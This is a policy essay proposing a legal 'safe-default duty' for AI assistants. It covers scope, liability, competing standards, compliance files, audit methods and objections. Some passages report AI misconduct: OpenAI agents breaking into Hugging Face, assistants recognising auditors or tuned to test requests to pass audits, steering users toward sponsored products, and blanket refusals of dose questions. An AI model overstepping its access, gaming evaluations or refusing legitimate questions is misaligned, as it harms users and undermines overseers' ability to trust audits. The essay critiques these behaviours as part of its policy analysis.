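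People's choice of assistant also depends on which ones websites allow. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the shopping agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, but a US appeals court overturned the injunction in August 2026. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that under the federal computer fraud law the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. If other courts agree, retailers will find it harder to use that law to block agents that compete with their own shopping assistants.

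## Writing a safe-default duty for assistants and checking that it is met

Existing law can cover an assistant that deceives people or hides a payment, but it rarely covers one that gives millions of people the same unsuitable suggestion honestly and without being paid to. A safe-default duty would fill that gap. When a user leaves a choice open, the company behind the assistant would have to ensure that the suggestion doesn't expose an ordinary user to serious avoidable loss. Recent chatbot bills and published proposals for auditing recommendation systems already contain many of the parts this duty would need.

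### Which requests the duty covers, and at what scale

It makes more sense to limit a safe-default duty to open requests on subjects where mistakes can be serious, users can't easily judge the answer, and experts largely agree on what is unsafe. Savings, medicine doses and password storage qualify, but vacation destinations, dinner plans and birthday poems don't.

Many US bills instead define the kind of chatbot they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes a group of bills that exclude customer service bots, research tools and internal business software. Those exclusions suit laws about emotional attachment to AI companions, but in a safe-default duty they would exempt a bank's customer service bot, which many people would ask about savings. The duty should therefore depend on what the user asks, regardless of which product answers.

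A safe-default duty could apply only above a size threshold, such as the DSA's 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the law firm Slaughter and May expects that it will have to comply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new obligations apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. By contrast, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), a model law from three US advocacy groups, sets no minimum size in its definition of a provider. Fairplay, one of those groups, reports that legislators introduced versions of it in seven states this year.

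Total users are a crude measure of risk, because a small medical app may suggest more doses than a large general assistant. A better threshold would count open requests on each covered subject. Suppose one in 1,000 answers about doses is dangerous. An assistant that answers 500,000 open requests about doses a month would give 500 dangerous answers, while a pharmacy app that answers 5,000 would give five. Because even five dangerous answers matter, the basic standard could apply to every provider, with extra testing and record-keeping for those that answer more than, say, 100,000 open requests a month on a covered subject.

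### Who answers for a bad default

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that duties to users should fall on whoever controls the relevant feature, and that companies that share control should share the duties. The model's developer controls its training. The app's operator controls its standing instructions, web search and paid placement. A business customer may control the product catalog and add its own instructions.

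Suppose a bank builds a savings assistant on another company's model. The bank should be responsible for the result if its instructions favor its own fund, and the model's developer should be responsible if the model gives the wrong deposit insurance limit in every app that uses it.

A customer who loses money usually can't tell which of these happened. Under New Jersey's bill A5607, which adapts the model law, developers and distributors could both be liable even if they took all reasonable care (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. A less severe rule would let the customer claim against the company that runs the app, which could then recover the money from the developer if the fault was in the model. Operators would then have a reason to ask for test results before choosing a model.

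Lange leaves open who should bear the duty when someone downloads a model and runs it independently. The developer can't update that copy, so whoever offers it to the public is in the best position to fix a bad default.

### Three standards a default could have to meet

| Standard | Main advantage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| No serious avoidable harm | Regulators can turn it into clear tests | It permits mediocre advice |
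| What informed users would choose | It respects people's own goals | Preferences are hard to measure, and the majority's choice may suit others badly |
| What a competent professional would advise | Professions already have rules and experts | It often requires facts the user hasn't given |

Consider someone who asks, "Where should I put $10,000?"

The no-serious-harm standard would rule out an unregulated scheme that could lose all of the saver's money. It might still allow an insured account that pays 0.5 percent when a similar one pays 4 percent, which would cost the saver $350 a year. The law would have to state whether a loss of that size counts as serious harm.

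To apply the informed-choice standard, a provider could explain the options to a sample of users and see what they pick. If 60 percent chose an easy-access account and 40 percent chose a stock fund, the account would become the default, even for people who would prefer the fund. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of Cass Sunstein's work, notes that a default's appeal depends on whether anyone can predict people's preferences. Savings preferences are hard to predict without knowing when the person will need the money.

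A competent financial adviser would ask about that and about debts. If the person owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest, paying it off saves about $2,000 a year, while the better account earns $400. Under the professional standard, the safe default is therefore to ask about these things before suggesting an account.

The standards lead to different answers to "How much acetaminophen should I take for a headache?" To avoid serious harm, the assistant should keep to the label's limits and mention that many cold remedies contain the same drug, because people who take both can overdose without realizing it. The informed-choice standard adds little, since hardly anyone who understood the risk would accept liver damage for slightly better pain relief. A pharmacist would also ask what else the person takes, whether they have liver disease, and whether the medicine is for a child,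 since a child's dose depends on weight.

The professional standard could also make providers worry about a separate rule, in Winters and colleagues' bill, that would bar a chatbot from implying that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's. An assistant can give an answer as good as a pharmacist's without claiming to be a pharmacist, but a cautious company may prefer that it give no answer.

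The no-serious-harm standard is the best legal minimum because a regulator can enforce it without deciding which product is best. The professional standard suits subjects where a licensed profession already has written guidance and a few questions can settle most cases. Informed choice is more useful for matters of taste, where a legal duty is less necessary.

A duty also needs a rule on conflicts of interest, because all three standards could allow a company to recommend a decent product for the wrong reason. Lange compares this to a trustee who puts a client's money into a venture the trustee profits from, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds. The company should remove such a conflict if it can, or else keep it from influencing the advice. Lange argues that if it can do neither, it should stop the activity.

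Burtch also points out that audits usually check whether a suggestion is acceptable for the person who receives it, but not what happens when many people adopt it. A provider could meet any of the standards and still send a million people's savings to one bank. For subjects where failures could happen together, the provider should also have to report the effective number of options it recommends.

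### How easily users can change the default

The assistant should point out the important choices it has made, name a reasonable alternative, and update whatever depends on a choice when the user changes it. If a user picks a different savings account, the transfer schedule should change too. If an agent has already opened the account, the user should have time to cancel without a fee.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and Akpinar, 2024) proposes measuring how far users can influence what a recommendation system shows them. A regulator could adapt this by telling an assistant that the user doesn't want to lock money away, then checking whether its later suggestions respect that.

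Some defaults should be harder to change than others. A user should be able to switch accounts with one sentence, but an assistant shouldn't suggest more than the maximum dose just because the user asks for it.

### The compliance file

A provider above the size threshold would keep a file with the following evidence.

| Item | What the provider records | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
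| High-volume open requests | The most common requests on each covered subject, with monthly counts | Compare the list with a random sample of anonymized requests |
| Pick rates | Each option's share of answers, with refusals and questions counted separately | Send the same requests through ordinary accounts |
| Override rates | How often users replace the pick, and how soon | Ask a sample of users whether they noticed the choice |
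| Tests after each update | Results for the old and new versions, with pass marks set in advance | Repeat the tests with requests the provider hasn't seen |
| Paid placement | Payments from, and ownership ties to, recommended companies | Change which seller pays and see whether the pick changes |
| Researcher access | Who applied, what they received and the reasons for any refusal | Let rejected researchers appeal to the regulator |

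Several published proposals could help to fill this gap. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose organizing audits under the DSA around risk scenarios. For savings, one scenario might be that a person puts their emergency fund in an account they can't withdraw from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose a way to translate legal rules into audit procedures, focusing on audits in which outsiders can only send requests and read the answers. In the savings scenario, an auditor could send two requests that differ only in whether the user may need the money soon, and check that the recommendation changes.

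The tests should use the product that consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini and to their APIs, the versions that software developers connect to. On average, the ChatGPT website and API shared only 12 percent of their cited web domains, and the Gemini website and API shared 14.8 percent. The models behind the websites and APIs may have differed, but that is a risk for any audit that uses the API instead of the website.

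Asking each question more than once also matters. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question on the ChatGPT website, two answers shared on average only 18 percent of their combined products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same phone as different products, but a file based on one answer per question would still miss most of what users receive.

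*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a test for paid placement that measures how much a sales message raises acceptance of a travel package. One AI model is told that the agency earns commission and writes the message. A second model plays the traveler and reads either that message or a plain description of the same package. A fixed formula then turns the traveler's reactions into a decision to accept or reject it. With one model as the traveler, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs. With another, the increase was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant in the main sample.

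Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading, because the test used only cases where the traveler was close to changing the decision, and no real travelers took part. Ordinary sales enthusiasm could also explain some of the increase, since the plain description contained none. A test would isolate the effect of the payment if it kept the assistant's instructions the same and changed only which hotel pays the higher commission.

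New Jersey's bill would generally limit the storage of chat logs to two years, but a poor savings default may do harm for much longer. The file doesn't need to contain private conversations, so a provider can delete the chats and keep the monthly counts, the test requests and the assistant's answers to those requests.

Outside researchers need guaranteed access because otherwise a company can decide what they see. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. Lange wants reviewers to have no commercial ties to the developer and the power to publish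 what they find.

### How a provider could comply only on paper

**Tuning to the test.** If a provider knows the test requests, it can train the assistant to answer those well and leave similar ones unchanged. It could also detect the auditor and give it better answers than the public gets. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models to simulate a related trick, in which a developer reports a model's response to a different input. Access to the models' internal workings was decisive for detecting the trick, but extra queries and computing power mattered more for estimating differences in how models treated two groups. The result may not carry over to assistants, which are far larger, but it suggests that ordinary queries may be enough to measure pick rates, while proving that a company hasn't manipulated the evidence may take deeper access. Auditors can make cheating harder by using new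 requests and ordinary accounts.

The duty should count a refusal as a failure when a safe answer exists. An assistant that answers every question about doses with "ask a doctor" will never suggest a dangerous dose, but the people asking may guess instead. Suppose 10,000 people ask, and good answers would harm one of them. If the assistant refuses, 1,000 of them guess, and 1 percent of those guess dangerously, ten people come to harm. Liu's audit checks for refusals and excessive hedging separately from steering, and found them in 55.9 percent of one model's sales messages.

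A provider could keep a bad default and add a warning. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. Without the warning and labels, only 22 percent noticed any bias when the chatbot argued for sponsored books. Warnings can add useful facts, but a regulator should judge the default by what happens to people who ignore them.

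**Protecting incumbents.** The easiest way for an assistant to look safe is to recommend the biggest bank or the best-known brand, which could shut out a new bank with the same insurance and a better rate. Zac and Gal found that assistants favored established brands. They suggest ranking products in ways that promote variety and limiting how much assistants steer people toward higher prices. A company may also favor its own products. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites an audit in which Amazon's recommendations favored its products over comparable ones from other sellers. The duty could require a published safety test that any product can take, and require the assistant to vary its recommendations among products that pass and are otherwise about equal.

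### Objections to a duty, and replies

**Governments could end up choosing the advice.** A regulator that can punish unsafe savings suggestions could press assistants to recommend government bonds. The no-serious-harm standard reduces this risk because it rules out bad options without choosing among the rest. The risk is greater under the professional standard, since official guidance could gradually become the only permitted answer. The regulator should have to publish its tests, and courts should be able to review them.

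A related objection is that people need practice in making decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people develop judgment by using it, so even a good recommendation can have a drawback. According to New Rambler Review's summary, Sunstein replies that forcing people to choose is also paternalistic when they would rather delegate. A safe-default duty doesn't make anyone ask for advice, and people can still compare savings accounts themselves if they want to. Mill's argument supports explaining a recommendation more than it supports leaving it unsafe.

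**Compliance costs more per user for small providers.** If a compliance file costs $200,000 a year, an app with 100,000 users spends $2 per user, while one with 100 million spends a fifth of a cent. Exempting providers below a size threshold from record-keeping would remove most of this burden, and small apps could rely on the model developer's tests for anything they haven't changed. However, people who use small apps would then be protected by weaker checks.

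Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, answers worries about feasibility by noting that doctors and lawyers already work under strict duties to their clients. The comparison helps only partly, because doctors and lawyers charge for their time and can examine or question each client, while a free assistant may answer millions of people who have each typed one sentence. This difference is a reason to limit the duty at first to a few subjects and a minimum standard.

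Liability could make answers worse. A provider gains little from a good answer but could lose a lawsuit over a bad one, so it may stop answering medical questions. Rules can also affect people they weren't written for. New York's S9051B, which became law in October 2026, restricts companion features for users under 18. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, argues that the law can also apply to general-purpose assistants and that all users will get the child's version until they prove they are adults.

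Counting refusals as failures would help, as would a defense for providers that ran the required tests and fixed problems promptly. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, includes a defense for companies that made reasonable efforts to prevent violations. With such a defense, though, a person harmed by a well-tested assistant might receive no compensation. A5607 would make it easier for that person to recover damages, but would also give providers more reason to avoid difficult questions.

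**Competition may correct bad defaults when users soon discover the mistake.** They can then leave the assistant, as they would a bad restaurant, and a rival can advertise better results. But a saver may never learn that a similar account paid 3.5 points more, and a rival assistant may suggest the same lower-paying account. Competition can also reward selling. Sunstein, who expects AI "choice engines" to help many consumers, warns in *Brave New World?* (2024) that companies could use them to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards. Publishing safety test results would help competition by letting users compare assistants before anything went wrong.

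**Existing law may be enough.** The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, already considers it likely unlawful for a business's AI agent to steer people against their economic interests, according to the law firm Ashurst. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), says businesses must quickly fix agents that break the rules, especially agents that deal with many people or with vulnerable customers. These rules may cover a lot of bad advice from shops and banks, but a general-purpose assistant with nothing to sell is a harder case. A regulator also may not discover a bad default until many people have followed it. A new duty would mainly add an obligation to look for such defaults before anyone complains.
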